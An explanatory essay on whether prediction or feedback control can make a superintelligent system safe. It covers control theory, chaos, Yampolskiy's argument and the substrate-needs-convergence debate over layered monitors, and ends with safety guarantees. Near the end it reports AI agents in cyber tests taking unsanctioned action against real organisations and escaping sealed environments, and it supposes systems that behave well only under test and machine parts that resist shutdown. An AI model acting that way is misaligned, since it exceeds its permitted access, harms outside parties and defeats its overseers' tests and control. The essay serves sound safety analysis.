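Several groups found versions of the theorem for systems without noise. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits more general versions to Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, among others. In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005), Nair and Evans extended the theorem to systems with random disturbances. The limit holds for every way of encoding the measurements and choosing the corrections, so a more intelligent controller can't get below it.

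Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that a controller receiving one message per step from a fixed list needs a list with one more message than the whole-number part of *a*, the factor by which the error grows each step. Fivefold growth therefore requires a list of six messages, or 2.58 bits per step. A list of five would exactly cancel the growth, but new disturbances would accumulate. If no disturbance exceeds 1 mm, a list of six can keep the error within 1/(1 − 5/6) = 6 mm, and a list of ten can keep it within 2 mm.

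Feedback doesn't reduce the total amount of information needed. If we treat pinball as a linear system, predicting 24 bounces in advance would require about 24 × 2.32 ≈ 56 extra bits of precision in the first measurement, which no instrument can supply. A device that corrected the ball at every bounce would need at least as many bits in total, but it could get them a few at a time from an ordinary camera.

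The comparison is rough because the theorem is about linear systems. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that error growth rates in a nonlinear system don't automatically give the right threshold, and that a machine can stay predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

Lost measurements make control harder too. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (2012) notes that the share of measurements a controller can lose and still stabilize a system also depends on how unstable the system is. If the error grows fivefold between measurements, each lost measurement multiplies the squared error by 25. When losses are random, the average squared error therefore stays bounded only if the controller loses fewer than one measurement in 25.

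If the disturbances have no upper limit, one of them will eventually push *x* outside the range that the messages cover, so the controller that Kostina and colleagues designed checks the size of *x* at regular intervals. If *x* is outside the range, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds *x*, then resumes correcting. They proved that an average of the error's size stays bounded for ever. That is enough for a system that can survive an occasional large error, but it doesn't guarantee that *x* will never exceed a particular limit.

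### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann said, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, arguing that a small push on a chaotic system leads only to another chaotic motion. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, write that Dyson's view was standard until 1990, when a new method proved von Neumann at least partly right.

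Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, began with the fact that a chaotic attractor usually contains infinitely many paths that repeat exactly. All of them are unstable, so the system soon leaves any path it comes near. Their method has three steps:

1. Study records of the system to find a repeating path with good properties, and estimate how the system behaves near it.
2. Let the system run freely until it happens to come very close to that path.
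3. Slightly adjust one setting of the system at each step to keep it there.

The rule from the chaos section, which replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), shows how this works. If *x* is exactly 0.75, it stays there, but any small deviation doubles at each step. Suppose a controller can change the multiplier 4 by at most 1%, to anything between 3.96 and 4.04. If *x* is at 0.75375, the uncontrolled rule would give about 0.7424. With the multiplier at 4.04, the next value is 0.7499, and much smaller changes to the multiplier can then hold *x* near 0.75.

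Nudges of up to 1% are strong enough only if *x* is within 0.00375 of the target. From a random start, *x* takes about 360 steps on average to come that close by itself. With nudges a tenth as large, the average wait would be about ten times as long. The controller only has to recognise when *x* is close enough and predict one step from there, so it doesn't need to predict when *x* will arrive.

Ott and colleagues tested the method by simulating a chaotic system with two variables. The average wait before control began grew as they made the nudges smaller, about as fast as their theory predicted. When they added noise, the system stayed near the chosen path most of the time but occasionally escaped and wandered chaotically until it returned by itself and control could resume. They pointed out that chaos can be useful, because a controller can choose among many paths and switch between them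 with small nudges. But the method can only stabilise paths that the system already has.

Waiting isn't practical in every system. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years for the weather over the whole Northern Hemisphere to match an earlier pattern to within measurement error. Waiting may also be dangerous, because the system can go anywhere on its attractor in the meantime. That is harmless if *x* is only a number, but in a reactor one of those states could be a meltdown.

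Some systems change as fast as a controller can respond. For such systems, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, calculated each correction one or more cycles ahead, which required longer forecasts. Feedback can therefore replace long forecasts if measurements arrive in time, the corrections are strong enough and the system can recover from errors along the way.

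### Predicting the winner without the moves

A weak chess player can predict the result of a game against a much stronger engine, even though she can't predict its every move. If she could, she would play as well as it does. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points below her opponent should score about 1% of the available points on average. This calculation uses only the two ratings, which come from past results, so it doesn't require predicting any moves.

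*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two writers on the difficulty of predicting a more intelligent agent. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge said that writers face this difficulty whenever they try to create a character more intelligent than themselves. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". On this view, as an agent becomes more capable, an onlooker should become less confident about its next action and more confident that it will reach its goal.

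To predict the result, the onlooker has to know the engine's goal. If somebody has secretly set the engine to lose, its skill will make her forecast wrong. Even if she knows the goal, she may be unable to predict other things she cares about. For example, she can be sure that the engine will win without knowing how many pawns it will have left. Yampolskiy similarly notes that most ways for an AI system to reach a desirable state have harmful side effects.

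The stronger side doesn't need to foresee every move. A chess engine may not predict which mistake a weak player will make, but it has a good reply to whatever she does. Similarly, a superintelligence might reliably defeat people whose individual decisions it couldn't predict. Protecting them could be harder than defeating them, because a plan that succeeds overall may still do a lot of damage along the way.

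### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so she can't predict its decisions.

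The argument has some force if "accurately predict" means predicting every decision in every situation. It then shows that at least one decision will surprise the predictor, but not how many will or whether any of them will matter. A beginner can correctly predict a chess engine's move if only one move is legal, and she will usually be right that the engine will take an undefended queen. She can make these predictions without being as good at chess as the engine.

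Predicting an agent's decisions also probably doesn't require the ability to make them. If a superintelligence honestly published its plans a day in advance, anyone who could read them could predict its actions. That wouldn't make the readers equally intelligent, because they couldn't have made the plans themselves.

Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. He still concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be 100% safe, though he thinks safer AI is worth pursuing. His conclusion assumes that a system is safe only if someone can foresee its individual actions. The seL4 kernel is a counterexample for one narrow kind of safety, because it protects memory from programs whose actions nobody has predicted.

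The proof also applies only to a weaker mind predicting a stronger one. A superintelligence would mostly have to predict people and physical systems, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof could matter when the superintelligence designs a successor more intelligent than itself. Yampolskiy quotes the answer that such a designer has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

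### What a generally capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide range of long, multi-step goals must have a world model. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Some AI researchers have hoped that intelligent agents could manage without one, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of the weather.

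The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a machine has a button that turns on a green light with some unknown probability. The agent must pull one of two levers and then press the button 100 times. It succeeds if it pulls the left lever and sees green at most 30 times, or if it pulls the right lever and sees green more than 30 times. A capable agent will choose the lever more likely to lead to success. By changing the number 30 and watching where the agent switches levers, an experimenter can estimate how many green lights to expect, and so the probability of green.

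Let *n* be the largest number of sub-goals in the sequences that the agent can handle. Let δ be its maximum failure rate, meaning that its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and an event with a probability of 30%, this maximum error is about 7 percentage points when *n* is 101 and about 0.7 when *n* is 10,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

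The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1% and *n* is 101, the error can be up to about 0.45 percentage points even for a perfect agent. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or as more than five times as likely as it is. The agent would have to handle sequences of about 200,000 sub-goals for the theorem to guarantee an error of no more than a tenth of the true probability.

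The assumptions are also strict. The world has a finite number of states, the probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out a world where some harm, such as human extinction, is permanent. The proof depends on this because the agent has to keep returning to the same state to try the same action again.

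Some of these assumptions aren't always necessary. In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues could recover a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the average failure rate was low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state, provided their failure rate is below 50%. Cifuentes warns that such an agent may reach a goal without realising it, and that the result may not hold if the agent also has to be quick.

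An agent with a narrower job can use a less complete model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. But even a complete model of single steps doesn't let an agent predict far ahead in a chaotic system. So the theorem gives good reason to think that a superintelligence would know a great deal about how the world works, but not that it would know what will happen in a hundred years.

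### Harm that feedback cannot correct

Feedback corrects errors after they happen, so it can't deal with irreversible ones. To avoid those, the agent has to act while its strongest action can still bring the system back. A ship that needs three kilometres to stop must detect a rock from at least three kilometres away. Its captain has to know the stopping distance, but she doesn't have to predict the whole voyage. With a new kind of danger, nobody may know where the point of no return is until someone has passed it. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to learn from the failure.

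Delayed harm can build up before anyone measures it. If the damage doubles every year but takes ten years to become visible, it will be about 1,000 times its original size when the first signs appear. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases two years later. Because the gases stay in the air for decades, researchers don't expect the ozone there to recover until the 2060s. Molina and Rowland didn't foresee the hole, but their forecast was good enough to justify acting more than ten years before scientists found it.

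*Unobserved* harm provides no feedback. By the data-rate theorem, a controller can't keep a growing error bounded without information about it, however intelligent the controller is. More often, the controller measures the wrong thing. As the cod off Newfoundland declined in the 1980s, the remaining fish gathered in smaller areas where trawlers could still find them, so catches per boat stayed high. The Canadian government relied partly on those figures and closed the fishery only in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. A superintelligence with only the catch figures could also have overestimated the stock, unless it had already worked out that cod might gather this way.

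## Whether a self-sustaining machine system could foresee the harm it causes

According to substrate needs convergence, the thesis behind the 2025 exchange, a self-sustaining machine system would cause harm that it could neither foresee nor correct in time, and that harm would end biological life. Forrest Landry developed the argument. Remmelt Ellen has tried more than ten times to summarise it, and he helped Will Petillo edit the version in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which has nine steps:

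1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of its parts start to favour growth more than it intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Holding back this selection takes more control than any system can have.
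6. Goals that serve the parts' own needs gradually replace all the others.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever goals it started with.

Petillo aimed only to show that this is plausible and took no position on whether it is true. Ellen agreed with readers of the post that step 5 is the main point of dispute.

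*Substrate Needs Convergence* claims that a machine system able to maintain itself and make its own replacement parts without people could never be compatible with biological life, even in principle. Today's chatbots fall outside this thesis because people build their chips and repair their data centres. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen counts a system as safe if conditions on Earth stay within the range that people need to survive. He defines the long term as for ever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. Landry's claim covers only a few hundred years, so proving that disaster comes eventually would not establish it.

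### How selection would act on machine parts

The machinery could change in many ways, for example if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, a program learns new code from its inputs, or a robot connects a replacement part differently. A few of these changes would help a part last longer or spread to more machines, and they would become more common without anyone planning it. Petillo compares these changes to cancer cells. The immune system destroys most cancer cells, but the ones that resist it can kill the body. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better than an immune system.

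A simulation from the early 1990s showed that something similar can happen in software. The ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer, Tierra, with copies of a self-copying program 80 instructions long and let errors occur at random. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code. This supports steps 3 and 4 for programs that copy themselves with errors. It doesn't test step 5, because Tierra had no mechanism for finding and removing parasites.

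Selection can build up changes only if copies inherit them. If a factory makes every part from one blueprint and checks the blueprint for errors, a change in a single part disappears when that part wears out. Learned code is more worrying because a learning system would probably copy what one machine learned to many others.

Step 7 also needs more support than Petillo gives it. He calls it uncontroversial because chip factories use temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. But people already live in towns near such factories. Ellen accepts that a machine can control temperature locally, but argues that machines would need countless other conditions too and could not control them all. How far those conditions would spread depends on how well the system controls itself, the subject of step 5.

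### Whether the system would know

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, and Petillo's critics generally accept that some surprises are inevitable. Landry goes much further, claiming that a superintelligence couldn't foresee whether its own existence would end in human extinction within a few hundred years. He based this claim on a supposed theorem about arbitrary programs. Like Rice's theorem, it would not settle the question for one particular system.

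This claim conflicts with the rest of his argument. Landry also wrote that humanity will "for sure" end up worse off if it builds such a machine. If he has a sound argument for that, a superintelligence could follow it and predict the outcome. It wouldn't have to predict which part would fail first, just as someone watching a chess engine can predict that it will win without knowing its moves. If he has no sound argument, a superintelligence might be unable to predict extinction, but then he can't be sure of it either.

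A commenter on Petillo's post made a similar point with a story. A villager who loves his neighbours learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a werewolf and kill them all, and that nobody can cure or cage him. The commenter thought the villager would give up his life while he still could, and argued that a superintelligence that cared about people would likewise shut itself down if the thesis were true. A defender of the thesis replied that the story assumes the machine will care about people for long enough to act on what it learns. If it discovered that lasting alignment was impossible, it might pursue other goals instead. That is a reasonable worry about the machine's motives, but it isn't evidence that the machine couldn't foresee the danger.

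Landry has a better argument about timing. Nobody has ever run such a machine alongside living things, so it would have no experience to learn from until the danger had begun. It might understand the problem only when it was too late to fix.

### Commanding the machinery or nudging the world

In a later post, Petillo contrasts two pictures of how a superintelligence would control things. In the first, it is a puppet-master commanding robots and factories it designed. In this picture, a defective robot is a minor problem, and every serious threat comes from outside. In the second, it resembles Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who predicts the course of civilisation with a mathematics of history and steers it with small nudges. Asimov made such prediction possible by treating people like the molecules of a gas, whose chaotic motions average out.

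Petillo thinks a self-sufficient machine would be in Seldon's position without the averaging. Its models would keep failing in major ways, small interventions wouldn't keep the world on course, and large ones would have even worse side effects. The control system is only a small part of the machine, and the machine is only a small part of the world. The control system can act on the world only through the rest of the machine, and what happens in the world then changes what the machine learns. Petillo says he might be clever enough to learn a new skill, but he couldn't control what kind of person he would be afterwards.

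Petillo decides between the two pictures by asking whether the world behaves more like a gas or like three bodies orbiting one another, whose real paths increasingly diverge from any simulation. But the Sun, Earth and Moon are three such bodies, and astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. The answer depends on how quickly errors grow compared with how often the controller can correct them. That probably differs across parts of the world, so a machine could be a puppet-master in its own factories but only nudge politics or ecosystems.

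### Whether chaos stays within bounds

One reader objected that chaos has limits. Nobody can say what the weather in New York will be in a month, but 500 tornadoes almost certainly won't flatten the city, and builders can make buildings that withstand nearly any weather. The reader thought a superintelligence could likewise build systems that stay within predictable limits.

Petillo accepted that this was a real point of disagreement. He replied that a machine introducing a new technology would have to predict how the whole world would eventually settle down, including any effect on the machine's own learning and values, and he doubted that chaos would stay within narrow limits. One of his examples is the plough, which produced more food but also contributed to denser populations, concentrated wealth and large-scale war, which in turn created demand for new inventions. He also points out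 that aircraft engineers have become very good at preventing crashes but have put much less effort into controlling flying's effects on society.

But new technology can also make the world more predictable. As *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out, a high-frequency vibration can keep a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) upright instead of swinging chaotically. Because the vibration is steady, the operator needs no forecasts or measurements of the pendulum's motion. A superintelligence could look for technologies that work like this. It could also introduce riskier ones on a small scale and wait to see what happens, although waiting helps much less with slow harm, such as the damage to the ozone layer.

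### A toy model of control

Petillo also put the thesis into a formula. If *x* is the machine's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, with positive values being good, then

*y* = *x*<sup>*a*</sup> − *x*<sup>*b*</sup>

The first term is the machine's capacity for control and the second is its need for control. If *b* is greater than *a*, the need grows faster than the capacity. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the formula gives these results:

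| Capability *x* | Capacity for control | Need for control | Effect *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The machine does some good below 1 and rapidly growing harm above it. Petillo argued that a machine staying below 1 would be too weak to do anything important, such as stopping other people from building dangerous machines.

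The threshold is at 1 only because both terms have a coefficient of 1. Suppose the capacity is *cx*<sup>*a*</sup> and the need is *dx*<sup>*b*</sup>. They are equal when *x*<sup>*b*−*a*</sup> = *c*/*d*, so the threshold is

*x* = (*c*/*d*)<sup>1/(*b*−*a*)</sup>

If *c* is 1,000 times *d*, and *a* and *b* are still 2 and 3, the threshold rises from 1 to 1,000. If *b* is also lowered to 2.1, the threshold rises to 10<sup>30</sup>. If instead *d* is 1,000 times *c*, with *b* back at 3, it falls to 0.001. The model gives no way to choose between these values. It also has no unit for capability, so nobody can say how powerful a machine with *x* = 1 would be.

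Even if *b* is greater than *a*, Petillo also has to show that the machine becomes useful only at a level of capability above the threshold. He argues that people would build it for very large tasks, such as preventing ecological collapse, which would require a minimum capability and therefore a minimum complexity. That is a good reason to expect a great need for control, but it doesn't show that the need would exceed the capacity to control it.

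Ellen thinks the need for control grows faster than the capacity for it because each new part can interact with all the others. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible groups. He adds that monitoring one part's side effects takes many other parts, which have side effects of their own. But designers can limit which parts interact. If each part connects to at most ten others, 100 parts have at most 500 connections and 1,000 parts have at most 5,000, so the number of connections grows no faster than the number of parts. A monitor also doesn't have to track every cause of harm, just as a smoke alarm can detect a fire without detecting what started it. Physical side effects such as heat and pollution are harder to confine, and for these the need for control might well outgrow the capacity. Petillo says the mathematics behind Ellen's claim is beyond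 his understanding.

### Comparing the machine with a world without it

In the 2025 exchange, Dakara greeted the writer of the replies as "Forrest", so the replies are very probably Landry's. Dakara argued that the thesis sets the wrong standard. If humanity would die out in 50 years without an aligned superintelligence and in 10<sup>12</sup> years with one, he said, alignment would have achieved enough, even though humanity dies out either way. Landry answered that such a powerful machine could cause extinction with a single mistake. He compared it to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own explosion because it is "aligned".

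Dakara's standard is the right one for deciding whether to build the machine, but it must count the harm the machine adds as well as the harm it prevents. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself over some period, and the machine would cut this to 1%. People are safer with the machine only if its own chance of destroying them over the same period is below about 9%. Dakara thought unknown dangers were no reason to reject the machine, because rejecting it could have unknown dangers too. Landry thought the two cases were very different, because the machine's physical needs would take it far outside the conditions living things can tolerate.

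Dakara then asked whether Landry would reject a cancer vaccine made from inorganic material if 150 years of tests had found no side effects. Landry replied that such tests can be reassuring about effects that grow steadily, but not about effects that grow exponentially. He has a point, but people can detect exponential growth early if they measure the right quantity.

Petillo also argued that people and machines should be treated differently because people depend on the living world, so they suffer when they damage it, which pushes them to stop. A self-sufficient machine wouldn't face that pressure. Dakara replied that the machine's values and security systems would also restrain it, and that it wasn't obvious that these restraints would be too weak, or that people's dependence on nature would be strong enough to save them. Petillo agreed that the relative strength of these forces was a central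 question, and that people should investigate it rigorously instead of assuming an answer.

### A hundred monitors

Dakara's main proposal was to protect the machine's values with many separate security systems. Some would block changes to its values, some would look for faults and vote on repairs, and others would shut the machine down if people came to harm. With 100 layers of defence, evolution would have to get past all of them at once, which is not how evolution usually works. The machine could also build 10,000 layers if needed.

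If each layer misses a fault 10% of the time, and the layers fail independently, the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.1<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>−100</sup>. Even if the fault only has to get past half of them to survive a vote, the chance is about 6 × 10<sup>−24</sup>. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that something defeats every layer at once, such as a mistake in a definition of harm that they all use. The chance that all 100 fail becomes

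0.01 + 0.99 × 10<sup>−100</sup> ≈ 1%

Adding layers soon stops reducing the chance of failure, which is 10.9% with one layer, 1.99% with two, 1.10% with three, and about 1% with any more. It falls below that only if the layers differ in ways that remove the common cause. Dakara suggested giving the monitors different designs, but if one superintelligence designs them all, they may all share its blind spots.

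Tuberculosis treatment offers evidence for and against layers. Doctors use several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in 100 million resists the second, only about one in 10<sup>14</sup> will resist both by chance. Yet strains that resist several drugs have spread, partly because some patients took only one effective drug at a time, which let the bacteria become resistant in stages. Dakara's layers would have the same weakness if one of them could fail without the others detecting it.

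Ellen accepts that redundancy works very well for individual bits. A computer that stores several copies of a bit can correct one that flips. But he argues that new kinds of error appear at each higher level. Checksums catch damaged messages and virus scanners catch known malicious programs, but a neural network can learn something harmful that neither would detect. Errors also become harder to define, because monitoring for harmful behaviour requires a definition of harm, while checking for a flipped bit only requires comparing two bits.

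Dakara also suggested testing the defences against the best human hackers and in 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each. If no run ended in a breach, the chance of a breach in the simulated world would almost certainly be below 0.1%. But every run would share the simulator's mistakes, so the result would be weak evidence about any danger the simulator left out.

### A shorter life or a simpler machine

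Dakara also suggested that the machine could spend 20 years giving people technology to help them survive and then destroy itself. It would then have to predict its own behaviour over decades instead of centuries. Landry objected that some of its parts might try to preserve themselves, and that if several such machines existed, one of them might not destroy itself. Dakara answered that the monitors would already have removed any part that resisted. The plan therefore depends on the same monitors, though for a shorter time. It also wouldn't stop slow harm the machine had already started, or harm from the technology it left behind.

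The machine could also stop increasing its intelligence, or deliberately leave some of its maintenance to people. If it couldn't survive without them, it would no longer be self-sufficient, and the thesis wouldn't apply to it. Petillo answered that somebody else would then build a machine without these restrictions, and that preventing this would force the safe machine to choose between power and integrity. Dakara thought the first aligned superintelligence could and should prevent others from building such a machine. Landry called this a fairy tale in which a white knight always saves the day.

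Petillo may well be right about competition, but his answer changes the argument. The thesis is that no machine of this kind can be safe. He allows that a restricted machine might be safe and predicts that people would build an unrestricted one anyway. Laws and international agreements could affect what people build, but they couldn't make a safe machine possible if it were logically impossible.

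### What a proof of step 5 would need

Petillo supports step 5 with analogies and says that proving it is beyond the scope of his post. He later mentioned that somebody else was working on a proof. When a reader asked for a link to one, Ellen explained why he wasn't posting it. He expected few readers to recognise it as a proof, because it uses unfamiliar analytical language and has to match how real physical systems work. He wanted people to understand the premises first, and said that a well-known researcher had dismissed the whole argument after some light reading. He had found two careful readers, including the researcher Anders Sandberg, and discussed the argument with them in three long calls.

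These are understandable reasons to explain an argument slowly, but nobody can check a proof they haven't seen. Ellen compares the proof to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which were also unfamiliar at first, but Gödel published his proof, so other mathematicians could check it. Ellen himself says this research is meant to verify that the premises are true of the world and that the reasoning is valid.

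A proof of step 5 would have to define a measure of control and show that a machine needs more of it than any machine could have. The data-rate theorem makes such a comparison for linear systems, but the minimum it sets is finite, so a controller with a good enough sensor can meet it. Step 5 would follow if the errors that lead to extinction grew faster than any physical sensor could report them, but Petillo's post doesn't show that they do.

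Researchers could test a smaller version of the claim in simulation. They could add monitors to a world like Tierra, let both the programs and the monitors become more complex, and measure whether the monitors fall behind. The result would depend heavily on the simulated world's design, but they could estimate *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for that world instead of guessing them.

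## What a safety guarantee requires of prediction

Ellen calls a machine system safe only if people could survive alongside it forever, whereas Dakara would accept one that made extinction less likely. Engineers usually ask for a *safety guarantee*, which is a justified upper limit on the probability of a specified harm, over a specified period and under stated assumptions. How much prediction this requires depends on how low the limit is, how long the period is and whether someone monitors the system.

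A guarantee that allows no chance of failure requires certainty. Proofs can provide this for events inside a computer, such as the seL4 kernel's protection of memory, but only if the hardware works as the proof assumes. On a real machine, the chance of failure can therefore be as high as the chance that one of the assumptions is false. Dam designers accept some risk from the start, such as a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 each year that a flood will overtop the dam.

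Other guarantees last only while somebody keeps checking. Suppose a crack in an aircraft's wing takes at least 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a dangerous one. Inspectors who look every 4,000 flights get at least three chances to find it. If they independently miss 10% of cracks at each inspection, at most one crack in 1,000 gets past them. Engineers must know how fast a crack can grow, but they don't have to predict where it will start. The guarantee ends if the airline stops inspecting, or if a new alloy cracks faster than the old one.

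### How yearly risks add up

The *hazard rate* is the chance of a failure in the next unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it is *h* per year and never changes, the chance of at least one failure in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A rate of 0.1% a year adds up to about 26% over 300 years, roughly the period in Landry's claim about extinction. To keep the total under 1% for that long, the rate has to stay below about 0.003% a year.

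| Hazard rate | Chance of failure within 300 years | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 26% | 100% |
| 0.003% a year, constant | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% a year at first, halving every century | 16% | 18% |
| 0.1% a year at first, halving every decade | 2% | 2% |

Any constant failure rate above zero eventually leads to failure, and arguments that no machine can stay safe for ever rely largely on this. But if the risk is about 1% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total never exceeds about 2%. Staying safe for ever therefore requires the failure rate to keep falling fast enough, but it doesn't require certainty.

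A guarantee would still require predicting that the rate will keep falling. If it fell for 50 years and then returned to 0.1%, the total over 300 years would be about 24%. The theory of substrate needs convergence predicts such a rise, while Dakara expects the machine's defences to prevent it.

### What testing can establish

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the system fails in less than 0.01% of cases, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they need about 47,000 trials.

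Nobody can run such trials for human extinction. To show by testing alone that a machine's hazard rate is low enough to meet the 1% limit over 300 years, someone would have to watch about 90,000 separate Earths for a year each and see no extinctions.

Aircraft software raised the same difficulty long before modern AI. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered the requirement that a critical flight system fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that engineers who start with no strong opinion about a program, and then see it run for some time without failing, can give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Other evidence, such as good development methods or a record of reliable earlier products, helps, but far too little to meet the requirement.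 They concluded that nobody could justify a claim of such high reliability with the methods then available.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. The paper says that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. The 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. The paper adds that its estimate could become invalid if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

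The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system that could recognise tests and behave well only during them would pass any number of trials.

### Why an incident rate may not transfer

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm.

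Incidents occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, but no single model had that rate. One model had nine incidents in 43 runs (21%), and another had one in 35 (3%). The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages that later agents found and used.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

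Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of a much larger set of tests, 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about 0.002% of runs, and AISI's rate was nearly 4,000 times higher. But every agent in AISI's exercise had the opportunity to act on real targets, while Anthropic's models had it only if the seal failed.

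Applying either rate to ordinary use requires predicting how an agent's behaviour changes with its access, its instructions and the difficulty of its task, and counting incidents under one set of conditions isn't enough to predict this.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to base guarantees on a model of the world as well as on tests. They compare this to the history of bridges. About 25% of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas a deeper understanding of the theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (Even 0.4% per decade adds up to 11% over 300 years.) Their approach, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

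1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where it is uncertain, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, by giving each person a set of possible behaviours without predicting which one will happen. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

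For example, a hospital might want a delivery cart that is never moving when it touches anyone. The cart travels at 1.5 metres per second. A fixed braking unit, which the navigation software can't override, takes half a second to react and then slows the cart by 1 metre per second every second. The cart therefore stops within 2 seconds and 1.875 metres. In the world model, a person can walk in any direction and change direction at any moment, but never moves faster than 2 metres per second. In 2 seconds she can cover at most 4 metres. Since 4 + 1.875 = 5.875, a unit that brakes whenever anyone comes within 6 metres will always stop the cart before contact, with at least 12 centimetres to spare.

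This model allows the person to be anywhere within four metres of her current position after two seconds. That is too broad to be useful as a prediction, but the set is sure to contain her actual position if she keeps to the speed limit, and the proof requires nothing more. With a set this large, the cart would hardly move in a busy corridor. If better sensors could show that she was sitting down, the model could use a smaller set and the cart could safely pass closer to her. In this kind of guarantee, better prediction mostly makes the system more useful, since it could already be safe by standing still.

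In a chaotic system, the set of possible outcomes grows quickly. After about 12 bounces in the pinball game, a set that is sure to contain the ball covers much of the board. That set is still enough to prove that the ball will stay on the board, but not that it will miss a particular disk.

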